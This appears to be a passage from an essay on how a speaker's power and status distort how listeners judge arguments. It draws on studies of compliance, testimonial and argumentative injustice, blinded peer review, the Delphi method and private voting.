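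An observer therefore has to see the listener in more than one situation to know why he agreed. Asking him in private would expose compliance but might miss identification, because he sincerely holds the belief while he is thinking of the chief. Even if he keeps the belief after moving to another hospital, it need not come from the argument. Kelman's test is better at separating power from credibility than at separating credibility from reasons, because the students who internalised opinions found the speaker credible and may have taken much of what he said on trust.

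Greater pressure can also produce more agreement without more belief. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, studied nine classes of seventh-graders in New Haven, most of whom preferred superhero comics to jungle stories. A visitor argued that jungle stories were better reading for younger children, and the pupils then wrote essays on the question. Another adult had already promised a copy of *Huckleberry Finn* to anyone who favoured the superheroes.

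Some classes received no further offer. In others, the visitor promised cinema passes to five of the pupils who wrote good essays on his side, but anyone who took his side gave up the book. In the remaining classes, he promised both the book and a pass to everyone who agreed with him. The table's last column shows the average change in opinion between questionnaires a week apart, on a scale from −24 to 24.

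| Reward for agreeing | Pupils who agreed completely | Average shift towards the visitor's view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0.73 |
| Uncertain | 68% | 4.52 |
| Certain | 80% | 2.56 |

A guaranteed reward produced the most agreement in the essays, but the uncertain reward produced the largest change of opinion. The gap between 4.52 and 2.56 narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. The pupils who chose the uncertain reward also gave up a free book, and may have talked themselves into the visitor's view to justify the sacrifice. Still, anyone who judged the visitor's success by the essays would have ranked the two offers in the wrong order.

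### What an assent is worth

Assent is weaker evidence that an argument is sound when disagreeing is risky. Suppose listeners assent to a sound argument with probability 0.95 in either case. If they can disagree freely, they assent to a flawed argument with probability 0.20. If disagreeing is risky, that probability rises to 0.80.

An observer who can't assess an argument starts out 50 per cent confident that it is sound, then sees one listener assent. If dissent is safe, and the listener would assent to a sound argument with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.20, the likelihood ratio is 4.75 and the observer should become 83 per cent confident. If dissent is risky, and the probability of assenting to an unsound argument is 0.80 instead, the ratio is 1.19 and the observer's confidence should rise only to 54 per cent.

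If five listeners assent independently, the observer multiplies their five ratios together. Five assents from free listeners give a ratio of about 2,400 and a confidence of over 99.9 per cent, while five from intimidated listeners give a ratio of about 2.4 and a confidence of only 70 per cent. A flawed argument would win assent from all five free listeners about once in 3,000 attempts, but from all five intimidated ones about once in three. About nine assents from intimidated listeners provide as much evidence as one from a free listener.

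Intimidation reduces the evidential value of objections less than that of assent. With the same figures, an intimidated listener objects to a flawed argument with probability 0.20 and to a sound one with probability 0.05, so an objection is four times as likely if the argument is flawed. If eight doctors nod and the ninth objects, the objection cancels the eight assents, and the observer should again think the argument about 50 per cent likely to be sound.

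Even 70 per cent is too high if all five listeners are afraid of the same person. Suppose that on three days out of four the chief is so angry that everyone assents to whatever she says. On the fourth day people speak freely, and assent to 80 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of flawed ones. Each listener still assents to 95 per cent of sound arguments and 80 per cent of flawed ones overall, as before. But the probability that all five assent is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8⁵ = 0.83 for a sound argument and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2⁵ = 0.75 for a flawed one. The ratio is 1.11, so an observer who doesn't know what kind of day it is should be only 53 per cent confident that an argument they all accept is sound.

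| What the observer sees | Free dissent | Costly dissent, independent listeners | Costly dissent, shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assent | 83% | 54% | 54% |
| Five assents | Over 99.9% | 70% | 53% |

When the listeners are all under the same pressure, five assents are slightly weaker evidence than one. The observer should expect unanimity on a day when nobody dares to object, so unanimity suggests that the chief is in a temper. With twenty assents, the observer's confidence would return almost exactly to 50 per cent.

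This also deprives the chief of evidence. If she thinks her colleagues feel free to disagree, she will treat five nods as near proof when they should only raise her confidence from 50 per cent to somewhere between 53 and 70. After a year without objections, she may conclude that her reasoning is very good, although her colleagues would have nodded at most of her mistakes too. Anyone who can reward agreement has this problem, including a developer training an AI model.

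It also affects the other people on the ward. A patient who hears that the whole team agreed will feel more reassured than the facts justify. The trainee has a doubt about the second drug, but he sees four colleagues nod and decides he must have missed something. Each of the four may have had the same doubt and drawn the same conclusion from watching the others.

### When leaders feel powerful

People may fall silent around a powerful person even if nobody threatens them. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) argue that leaders who feel powerful talk more, and that their team members conclude that the leader doesn't value their views. The members then share less of what they know, and the team performs worse.

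The Institute for Public Relations' *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture* summarises a study in which 106 students formed 20 teams and went on a simulated expedition up Mount Everest. The researchers made some of the leaders feel powerful by asking them to recall a time when they had power over someone. Those leaders' teams reached 59 per cent of their goals, compared with 76 per cent for the other teams, according to O'Connell's *When You Feel Powerful You Talk Too Much* (2013).

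Tost and colleagues found the effect only when the leader held a formal position. They explain that nobody can dominate a conversation unless others give way, and people give way more readily to someone with a title. The effect also depended on what leaders believed about their teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* reports that when researchers told leaders that everyone had something unique to contribute, the leaders were more open to other people's ideas and their teams did better.

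Twenty teams is a small sample, and reaching goals on a simulated mountain only indirectly measures how well people judge arguments. According to Bazerman, Minson and colleagues in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, Harvard placed one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, on leave in 2023 and asked journals to retract four of her articles because of concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The leadership paper was not one of the four, but its results would be more convincing if an independent team replicated them.

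Power also affects how people listen. In experiments reported in 2007, Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and colleagues made some participants feel powerful and others powerless, either before or after a message containing strong or weak arguments. Those who felt powerful beforehand paid less attention to the message, so the strength of the arguments affected them less. When the feeling came afterwards, argument strength affected the powerful participants more than the powerless ones.

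Briñol and colleagues explain both results by supposing that power makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking. Power gained before a message makes them more confident in their existing opinion, so they see little need to listen, while power gained afterward makes them more confident in their reaction to what they heard.

If this explanation is right, feeling powerless may make the trainee listen to the chief's argument more carefully than she would listen to his. But if he finds a flaw and then remembers that she is the chief, he may lose confidence in his objection. If he then kept quiet, it would be because he was no longer sure he had found anything wrong, rather than because he was afraid to say so. However, the experiments changed how powerful people felt in general and did not give the speaker actual power over them.

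### Nurses and co-pilots

Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience in working hospitals in 1966. A man telephoned 22 nurses who had never met him, said he was a doctor, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label listed 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The drug was a harmless placebo, and 21 of the nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses and student nurses, nearly all said they would refuse.

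Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They arranged for doctors to order an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and allowed the nurses to consult one another. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give it. The two experiments differed in several ways, so nobody can say which change made the nurses refuse. But the contrasting results fit the view that people resist a superior more easily when they know the subject and can discover that a colleague shares their doubts.

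Much of the evidence from aviation comes from accidents. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents to which the crew's actions had contributed. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error. The captain had been flying the plane in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. One explanation is that captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains. But captains may also choose to fly when conditions are difficult, which would raise their share of accidents even if first officers always spoke up.

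None of these findings shows what the nurses or first officers believed. A nurse who gives an overdose may not have noticed the label, may have assumed the doctor had a special reason, or may have known the order was wrong. These cases need different remedies, and encouraging people to speak up helps only if they have an objection.

### Rejecting an argument because the boss made it

A listener who knows all this can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the trainee resents the chief and dismisses her argument about the kidneys as a way of showing who is in charge. Her power has then affected his judgement as much as a timid colleague's, and if she is right, the patient will be just as badly off.

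Psychologists call one form of this reaction reactance. In 1966, Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened try to reassert it, sometimes by moving towards the opposite view. Kelman had suggested something similar about the comic books. A pupil who feels pushed may write what the visitor wants while silently arguing against it.

His results only weakly support this. In the classes with the certain reward, the nine pupils who completely refused to take the visitor's side moved about 5 points away from his opinion. But in the classes with no reward, the 14 who completely refused moved away almost as much, about 4.6 points. Most of the nine pupils' resistance may therefore have come from dislike of the message rather than from the pressure.

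The likelihood ratio shows how far suspicion of a powerful speaker can justifiably go. Suppose the hospital's finance director argues for the second drug because it is cheaper, and would have done so whether or not it worked. The ratio for her recommendation is 1, so a listener who was 50 per cent confident that the drug works should stay at 50 per cent. To go lower on her word alone, he would need a reason to think she is more likely to recommend drugs that don't work than drugs that do.

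Listeners who want to look independent also make their reactions weaker evidence of whether an argument is sound. Trainees who admire anyone who stands up to the chief might object to half of her sound arguments and 60 per cent of her flawed ones. Their assent is then only 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed, a likelihood ratio hardly better than that of an intimidated listener's assent. Their objections also tell the chief almost nothing, because they are only 1.2 times as likely if the argument is flawed.

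### How much is rank worth?

Rank sometimes reflects knowledge, so ignoring it completely would waste evidence. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors are very good and choose the better of two drugs 80 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 60 per cent of the time. The hospital promotes 30 per cent of the very good doctors and 10 per cent of the others. Three-quarters of the promoted doctors will then be very good, and promoted doctors will choose correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those not promoted.

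Even when very good doctors are three times as likely to be promoted, rank should raise a listener's confidence by only about six percentage points if the listener knows nothing else. It shouldn't raise it at all if the hospital promotes people for a self-assured manner unrelated to skill. The chief's own record, if the trainee knows it, is usually a better guide.

Rank can be useful regardless of who is right. Tost and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchy can help people coordinate. If a patient's heart stops, the team needs one person to give instructions, and a trainee may reasonably obey an order he thinks is second best. He is following a command, so he can keep his own opinion and raise it afterwards.

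A senior position can also give someone knowledge she didn't have when she was promoted. The chief sees patients on every ward and hears about problems that a trainee would never come across. But she depends on other people to report them. If the night nurse has noticed two bad reactions to the second drug but kept quiet because the chief dislikes interruptions, the chief will recommend the drug without knowing about them, despite her twenty years' experience.

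## When is it wrong for status to decide how an argument is received?

Suppose the night nurse does report the two bad reactions to the second drug, but the chief discounts his report because he has a foreign accent. She has misjudged the evidence, since his accent has nothing to do with whether he can tell that a patient is confused. Many people would say she has also wronged him, even if no patient comes to harm.

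Fricker (2007) explains in *Testimonial Injustice* that this injustice happens when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. The listener may miss out on knowledge, and also wrongs the speaker as a knower, meaning someone who can learn things and pass them on.

Fricker accepts that listeners need stereotypes, because nobody can investigate every stranger. "Doctors know about medicine" is a stereotype that usually serves patients well. A stereotype becomes a prejudice when people hold on to it against the evidence for an ethically bad reason, such as contempt for a group. A listener can therefore misjudge a speaker without being prejudiced. In one of Fricker's examples, a philosopher discounts a man's opinion about ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, when he is an ethicist in a medical department. The ethicist receives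 less credibility than he deserves, but Fricker calls this an innocent error.

Fricker is mainly concerned with prejudices about race, gender and class, but the same test applies to professional rank. The chief doesn't wrong a first-year student by trusting the pharmacist more about doses, but she might if he had been right for months and she still ignored him because she couldn't bear a student correcting her.

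Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in 1930s Alabama tries Tom Robinson, a black man, for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and that an accident had disabled Robinson's left arm. The jury still convicts him. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty. Prejudice has changed what they believe and not just what they agree to in public, so a secret ballot would have produced the same verdict.

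### Can too much credibility be an injustice?

Fricker thinks giving a speaker too much credibility is not normally a testimonial injustice. It can cause trouble, as when patients treat an overworked family doctor's best guess as a specialist's advice, but they haven't insulted him as a knower. She also thinks they haven't taken anything from anyone else, because credibility isn't scarce like money or health care. She allows one probable exception. If everyone has believed a boy from a ruling elite too readily all his life, he may become too arrogant to learn, and all those occasions together may have wronged him.

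The philosopher José Medina disagrees in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011). He accepts that credibility can't run out, but thinks people judge it by comparison, so that trusting one speaker too much is linked to trusting another too little. Fricker herself describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and the girl's.

A calculation supports Medina. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. A listener who knows nothing else should be undecided. If he judges the second witness correctly but wrongly thinks the first is right 95 per cent of the time, he will be 83 per cent confident in the first one's story. He favours that story even though he has given the second witness the credibility she deserves. Credibility may not be scarce, but the listener can't believe both stories.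 In *Credibility Excess and the Social Imaginary in Cases of Sexual Assault*, Yap (2017) accordingly argues that we should consider how much credibility many perpetrators receive as well as how little many victims do.

Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, used computer simulations to look for harm in cases where nobody receives too little credibility. Simulated medical researchers choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. They use whichever they think is better, share their results, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their reports are 85 per cent accurate, but members of a dominant group overestimate the accuracy of one another's.

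A researcher who trusts other people's reports too much overreacts to them. Suppose a new treatment works 60 per cent of the time if it is better than the old one and 40 per cent if it is worse. A researcher who is 80 per cent confident that it is better then hears of four more failures than successes. If she allows for inaccurate reports, her confidence drops to 56 per cent and she keeps using the treatment. If she thinks the reports are infallible, it drops to 44 per cent and she gives the treatment up. Once everyone gives it up, nobody collects more evidence, so the community stays wrong if the treatment is in fact better.

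In Dyck's simulations, excess trust within the dominant group made the community less likely to discover the better treatment, but quicker to do so when it succeeded. The dominant group benefited disproportionately from the added speed, which Dyck considers unjust. But its members also ended up wrong more often than if they had trusted one another correctly.

In *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, Davis (2016) describes excess credibility that harms the person who receives it. A man in a shop asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. When she says that she doesn't work there, he replies that he knows, but she's a woman. The philosopher Uma Narayan, who is Indian, wrote that students consulted her about Hindi films and goddess worship, which were far from her field. According to Davis, people who do this treat the speaker as interchangeable with anyone else from the same group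 and welcome her into the conversation only as the group's representative.

A defender of Fricker could answer that the stereotype does the harm and the high credibility is only a symptom of it. In practice the two are hard to separate. If doctors always ask their Nigerian colleague about malaria and never about kidneys, they give him too much credibility on one subject and too little on the other.

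Lackey argues that giving false confessions too much credibility is itself a form of testimonial injustice. Police may believe a frightened suspect's confession but not his later retraction.

### When no premise depends on trust

The jurors in Robinson's trial knew about the girl's injuries and his disabled arm, so his lawyer's argument would have been just as good if Robinson had never spoken. In *Argumentative Injustice*, Bondy (2010) extends Fricker's idea to cases like this. He defines argumentative injustice as giving an argument too much or too little credit because of a prejudice about the arguer's social identity. The prejudice may affect how believable the premises seem or how well they seem to support the conclusion.

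Bondy explains how a speaker's status can change the way an argument is received even when listeners don't have to take anything on trust. Listeners can't examine every step, so they challenge the ones that feel wrong and accept the ones that feel right. These feelings are often a good guide, but dislike of a speaker can produce the same unease as a real gap in the reasoning.

Suppose the nurse points out that the chart records the same dose at eight o'clock and again at twenty past, so the patient has probably had it twice. Anyone can look at the chart. A doctor who thinks nurses are careless may still feel something must be wrong with the argument, and suggest somebody wrote the same dose down twice. If the chief had made the point, the doctor would have gone straight to the patient. Bondy's own example is about giving a speaker too much credit. He imagines hearing a brilliant professor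 draw a conclusion that doesn't seem to follow, and being tempted to take the professor's word that it does.

Bondy considers excess credit an injustice because arguing is supposed to let the better reasons settle a question. He adds that it can harm the arguers who receive it, since they may become overconfident or stop hearing criticism. "Injustice" seems a strong word for what happens to a professor whose audience admires her too much. The word is a better fit for what happens to people who disagree with her, who may lose despite having better reasons.

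### Does metadistrust leave anything to rely on?

Bondy's remedy is metadistrust, which means distrusting one's own inclination to trust or distrust people one is prejudiced about. He rejects the simpler idea of giving bonus points to arguments from groups one looks down on. To know how many points to add, a listener would need to know how far prejudice had lowered the score, and would then already know the argument's worth. He also opposes assuming that one's doubts about such speakers are mistaken, because this would reverse the unfairness instead of removing it.

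He proposes two rules instead:

- A listener who is prejudiced against the speaker, and feels that a step is wrong, should look for reasons against it. If he finds none, he should accept the argument.
- A listener who is prejudiced in the speaker's favour, and feels that a step is right, should look for reasons to support it. If he finds none, he should ask the speaker for more.

In *When Reasons Don't Work*, Bondy (2009) called an earlier version "indirect affirmative action". He admitted that it would slow discussions down but thought the delay was worthwhile.

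Someone who distrusts his own trust can still judge an argument, because metadistrust requires him to set aside only one reaction, to one kind of speaker. The prejudice can also affect how he judges the reasons he finds. The doctor who thinks nurses are careless can probably find an objection to the nurse's argument and sincerely think it a good one. But he can still count the tablets, or ask a colleague who doesn't share his prejudice. Bondy agrees that no argument could succeed if every step needed a further defence, and expects people to go on using their feelings where they have no reason to suspect prejudice.

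Bondy's rules have a more serious fault. Suppose a listener with no medical training can't think of any reason for or against a step in an argument about how the liver clears drugs. Under the first rule, he should accept the argument from a speaker he looks down on, and under the second, he should ask for more support from a speaker he admires. His reasons are the same in both cases, so he is responding differently only because of who is speaking. He has reversed his prejudice, which Bondy wanted to avoid. His failure to find a flaw is also weak evidence that the argument is sound if he would miss most flaws, as Scott Alexander did when he read Velikovsky.

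Bondy gives better advice elsewhere in the same paper, where he says metadistrust may lead to trust, suspended belief, further inquiry or even distrust. A listener who finds no reason to accept or reject an argument should stay undecided, whoever made it.

Recognising a prejudice doesn't remove its effects. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, compares this to people's reluctance to eat cockroach-shaped chocolate, even though they know it is only chocolate. He draws on Yap's earlier argument that a sexist remark about a woman's reasoning can damage her credibility even if everyone who hears it rejects it. So the doctor should check whether the patient had the drug twice, not just remind himself that nurses are as careful as doctors.

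### Who gets to sound reasonable?

Bondy assumes that reasons should decide the outcome of an argument. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this ideal its best-known form, describing a discussion in which the only force is that of the better argument. In the 1980s he set out rules for such a discussion, adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to prevent them. Habermas knew that real discussions fall short of this ideal, but he thought that people who argue seriously have to presuppose it, because it makes no sense to say that an argument convinced people who were forced to agree.

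The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in 1996 that a discussion can shut people out even when nobody threatens them. She thought theorists of deliberation favoured assertive, unemotional and formally organised speech, which is more common among educated, privileged people. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count alongside argument. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that learning the approved style may not help, because audiences ignore some people however well they argue. She suggested that citizens should give testimony about their own lives, without having to look for common ground first.

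The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Argumentation* describes a related problem that Janice Moulton identified in 1983. If people think a good arguer must be aggressive, they will consider a woman competent only if she seems aggressive. But they may see her as aggressive merely for stating her opinion, and then think she is behaving badly.

These objections show that freedom to speak doesn't by itself make a discussion fair. They don't refute Habermas's ideal, because anyone who complains that confident speakers win with worse reasons assumes that better reasons ought to win. Some people also tell stories better than others, and a moving story may describe a very unusual case. Seyla Benhabib replied to Young that greeting, storytelling and rhetoric could not become the public language of democratic institutions.

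A story can provide a premise for an argument. Suppose a patient says he stopped taking a drug because it made him too dizzy to climb the stairs to his flat. A doctor who waits for a formal argument may miss a side effect that the drug's trials did not record.

### Experience and personal attacks

The patient's remark is good evidence partly because he has taken the drug. A committee that didn't know who made it couldn't tell whether it came from experience or from a rumour. Hiding a speaker's identity can therefore remove useful information as well as prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that identity can also be relevant when people describe discrimination they have experienced.

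This is consistent with Davis's complaint about treating people as spokespersons if the listener relies on what this particular speaker has experienced, instead of guessing from the speaker's appearance. The chief has good reason to ask the nurse what happens on the ward at night, because he works that shift, but his accent gives her no reason to think he can tell her what immigrants in general want from hospitals.

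Facts about a speaker can also justify doubt. Logicians call a response that appeals to the speaker's character or circumstances an *ad hominem* argument, and twentieth-century theorists usually treated it as a fallacy. Bondy argues that it can be legitimate when a premise rests on the speaker's word. In his example, Marla accuses her sister Carla of stealing her shoes. Carla says she couldn't have, because she was asleep. Their mother has never known Carla to lie but has often caught Marla lying, so she believes Carla. Marla complains that their mother is biased against her, and Bondy agrees but thinks the bias is justified.

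He contrasts this with a critic who says Donald Trump is "kind of a jerk" and therefore rejects his argument that torture is necessary to keep America safe. Bondy says that even a justified judgement of Trump's character would be irrelevant to whether torture works. If the audience had only Trump's word for it, they could reasonably ask whether he had been accurate about such matters before.

Similarly, the trainee can fairly reply "the manufacturer pays you" when the sales representative describes unpublished results from memory, but not once the trainee has all the results.

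Bondy doubts that an attack on the speaker can ever count against the step from premises to conclusion. That seems right when the listener can follow the step. A listener who can't follow it is relying on the speaker's judgement about that step too, so it is still fair to question the speaker's competence.

### What a powerful speaker owes a listener

If a fact about the speaker would give the listener good reason to doubt a premise, the speaker should normally disclose it. The trainee can't allow for a consulting fee he doesn't know about. He might ask a fellow trainee whether a drug company paid her, but he probably wouldn't dare ask the chief, so the chief has a stronger duty to tell him without being asked.

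She should also correct him if he trusts her too much. Bondy suggests that speakers who expect too much deference should remind the audience that they are fallible and ask for criticism. Saying "I haven't read the trials in patients with failing kidneys" is more useful than saying "I could be wrong", which is easy to ignore, because the trainee then knows which premise to check. Fricker's family doctor has a harder problem, since his patients have nobody else to ask and might lose confidence in him altogether. He can still tell them which answers are guesses without apologising for everything he says.

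If the chief wants the trainee's opinion, she should ask for it before giving her own. Once she has announced her choice, he can't disagree without contradicting her, and she learns little from his agreement if disagreeing is risky. She shouldn't ask if nothing he says could change her mind. He would be taking a risk for nothing, and she could later claim that he had agreed.

The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that even honest, rational persuasion can be disrespectful. Suppose the chief tells the trainee, unprompted, that he shouldn't apply for a research post abroad. She points out that he has two small children, the hours are long, and most applicants fail. Everything she says is true, and she means well. On Tsai's account, she may still be treating him paternalistically if she speaks because she doubts his ability to find or weigh these reasons, conveys that doubt, and deprives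 him of the chance to think the matter through himself. Her power makes this worse, because he can't easily tell her to mind her own business and may wonder whether she will refuse him a reference.

Friends often give each other unrequested advice, and a general ban on it would leave people to make avoidable mistakes. Tsai claims only that such persuasion can be wrong, and the harm a bad decision would do to other people matters too. When the patient's drug is building up to a harmful level, the chief shouldn't keep quiet about the kidney result so that the trainee can enjoy discovering it. She has a much better reason to wait for him to ask before advising him about his career. If she knows something he couldn't find out, such as that the research post is about to lose its funding, she can tell him that and let him work out the rest.

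## Which procedures separate argument from speaker, and how well do they work?

Even if the chief sincerely promises to welcome objections, the trainee can only find out whether she means it by risking one. A hospital can reduce that risk, for example by hiding who made an argument or by collecting opinions before anyone senior speaks. A speaker's identity can be evidence, change how charitably people listen, and put them under pressure. Most procedures address only some of these influences.

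### Hiding the author's name

Blinding hides the speaker's identity from the people who judge the argument. If doctors read the chief's argument on an unsigned sheet, they can't defer to her, fill gaps in her argument out of respect or worry about annoying her. They also can't take her twenty years of experience into account, so blinding removes good evidence along with those influences.

Most trials of blinding come from peer review. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote a paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a computer science conference with 500 papers. They randomly split the reviewers into one group that could see the authors' names and one that couldn't, then assigned each paper two reviewers from each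 group.

They then estimated how much having certain kinds of author changed a paper's odds of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who saw the names, controlling for the blinded reviewers' quality scores. The last column below applies each odds multiplier to a paper that would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of a favourable recommendation.

| Type of paper | Odds multiplier | Chance of a favourable review |
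|---|---|---|
| From a top company | 2.10 | 41% |
| By a famous author | 1.63 | 35% |
| From a top university | 1.58 | 34% |
| With a female author | 0.78 | 21% |

The figure for female authors could easily be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant.

The effect sizes are less certain than they look. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names bid for fewer papers and favoured top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues point out that blinded and unblinded reviewers may therefore have chosen the same paper for different reasons. The quality scores were also rough, since two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If companies' papers were better in ways those scores missed, a reviewer who saw names but responded only to the text would still seem to favour companies.

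This kind of noise also weakens a famous earlier study. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers spotted three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But a journal that rejected 80 per cent of papers at random would also reject about seven out of nine.

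The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* describes a randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*. Reviewers who knew the authors' identities favoured papers whose first authors lived in richer countries or countries where people speak better English. Hiding the names reduced this advantage but didn't change how papers by men compared with papers by women.

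*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a field experiment with 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who could see authors' names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors and rated those with Asian first authors lower than those with white ones. But male first authors received slightly higher ratings under both systems, and the gap was larger when reviewers couldn't see the names. Blinding can't remove a difference that comes from the text, whether in its quality or in a style that reviewers prefer. The two systems agreed on only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers' judgements are noisy under either system.

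Blinding causes fewer problems than editors often fear. The researchers who ran the *Functional Ecology* trial reported in an article for LSE (2023) that anonymous papers made it easier to recruit reviewers. But the American Economic Association said in 2011 that it would end double-blind review because anonymity was hard to maintain and deprived reviewers of useful information, such as possible conflicts of interest.

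One compromise is to hide authors' names until reviewers have scored the paper. Tomkins and colleagues did this, revealing the names before the final discussion. The previously blinded reviewers then changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the names late therefore doesn't seem to have undone the blind judgements, although an effect on a few papers would have been hard to detect.

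### Guessing who wrote it

The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) describes a study in which 60 per cent of reviewers knew or suspected who had written a supposedly anonymous paper. Of those, 90 per cent were right, so over half of all the reviewers had identified the author.

Some authors are easier to identify than others. Tomkins and colleagues mention software by Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost that identified authors 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time if they had published at least 100 papers. If human reviewers show the same pattern, blinding fails most often for the eminent authors whose names have the largest effect.

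Less prestigious authors may do worse when anonymity fails. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined decisions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference with double-blind review. Among papers with equal review scores, less prestigious authors did worse by 3.4 points if an early copy online made the authors identifiable, but by only 0.2 points if there was no such copy. People who post early copies may differ in other ways from those who don't, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that the names caused the gap.

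Removing names, references and personal quirks of style may not be enough to hide who wrote a paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that AI language models could narrow down a paper's likely authors from its title and abstract alone. In one test the model kept the true author on its list of likely authors in 84.1 per cent of cases, but the task was easier because the other candidates worked in unrelated fields. The model seemed to rely mainly on the research topic and how the author framed the problem, neither of which an author can disguise without changing the paper.

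Blinding can help even when it only partly works. A reviewer who suspects that Vernon Smith wrote a paper has less reason to trust it than one who sees his name on it, and some reviewers won't guess at all. The *Functional Ecology* researchers concluded that occasional failures of blinding did not cancel its benefits.

Peer review also hides reviewers' identities from authors, which protects reviewers from authors who might later decide on their grants or jobs. *ECHO* (2026) describes a failure of this protection at ICLR 2026, where a software fault exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, about 45 per cent of the total. People then reportedly harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe reviewers. Hiding reviewers' identities removes only this pressure, and a reviewer who sees a famous author's name can still read the paper too charitably.

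### Collecting opinions before the chief speaks

Speakers can't be anonymous on a ward round, because everyone sees who is talking. But after the chief makes her argument, she can ask each doctor to privately write down an opinion and a reason before discussion begins. This stops the doctors from copying one another, and leaving the notes unsigned removes most of the risk of contradicting her. They may still trust her too much or interpret her argument too charitably, because they heard it from her.

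In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time when they answered aloud, but much less often when they wrote their answers privately. The lines were easy to judge, so many of those who conformed aloud probably knew the right answer.

A group can lose accuracy when its members copy the first speaker. Suppose five doctors each choose the better drug 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each writes down a choice privately, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If four of them wait for the first to speak and then agree, the group will be right only 70 per cent of the time, even though it is unanimous. Private notes help less if all five learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

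Private notes take a few minutes, and some people defend a view more stubbornly once they have written it down. A note that says only "second drug" also leaves out what its writer knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups tend to discuss facts everyone already has, so the chief should ask for anything the others may not know. The two bad reactions the night nurse knows about would then come up in the discussion even if his vote went the other way.

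Hearing junior members first is an older and easier way to reduce the pressure. Under the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, the least senior judge speaks first in capital cases. On the ward, this works only if the chief presents the patient's results but holds back her own argument until the others have spoken. The trainee still has to speak in front of her, and those who speak after him have already heard his view. Support for the custom comes more from long use and common sense than from experiments.

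Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts. The experts never meet, and each answers a questionnaire privately. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons for the more unusual ones. The experts can revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds. Each expert can learn from another's argument without knowing how eminent its author is.

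In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They were more accurate than the average of people's first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Much of this work used students answering general-knowledge questions, so it is weaker evidence about experts with specialised knowledge.

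The method is slow, and some experts drop out between rounds. The coordinator also has a lot of influence and can mislead the group by passing on only the reasons for one side, as the sales representative did with his three favourable studies. Experts who move towards the group's average may have found a better argument or may just dislike being the odd one out. Asking them to explain each change helps to show which.

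### What a listener can do alone

The trainee can try to restate the chief's argument in his own words before deciding whether he agrees. This tests whether he has followed the reasons or just enjoyed the feeling of following an expert. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and locks. When participants had to write out how one worked, they rated their understanding lower than before.

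Restating an argument doesn't tell the trainee whether its premises are true or protect him if he then objects. It can also hide a gap in the argument. If the chief never said why the second drug suits patients with failing kidneys, a respectful trainee may supply the reason himself without noticing. He should compare his version with what she said, and treat any step he added as his own claim to check.

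He can also imagine the same words coming from someone else, such as the pharmacist or a fellow trainee he dislikes. If he would have asked that person what "equally well" meant, he should ask the chief. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar exercise by having people with strong opinions about the death penalty evaluate research on whether it deters murder. Participants were less biased if they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't help.

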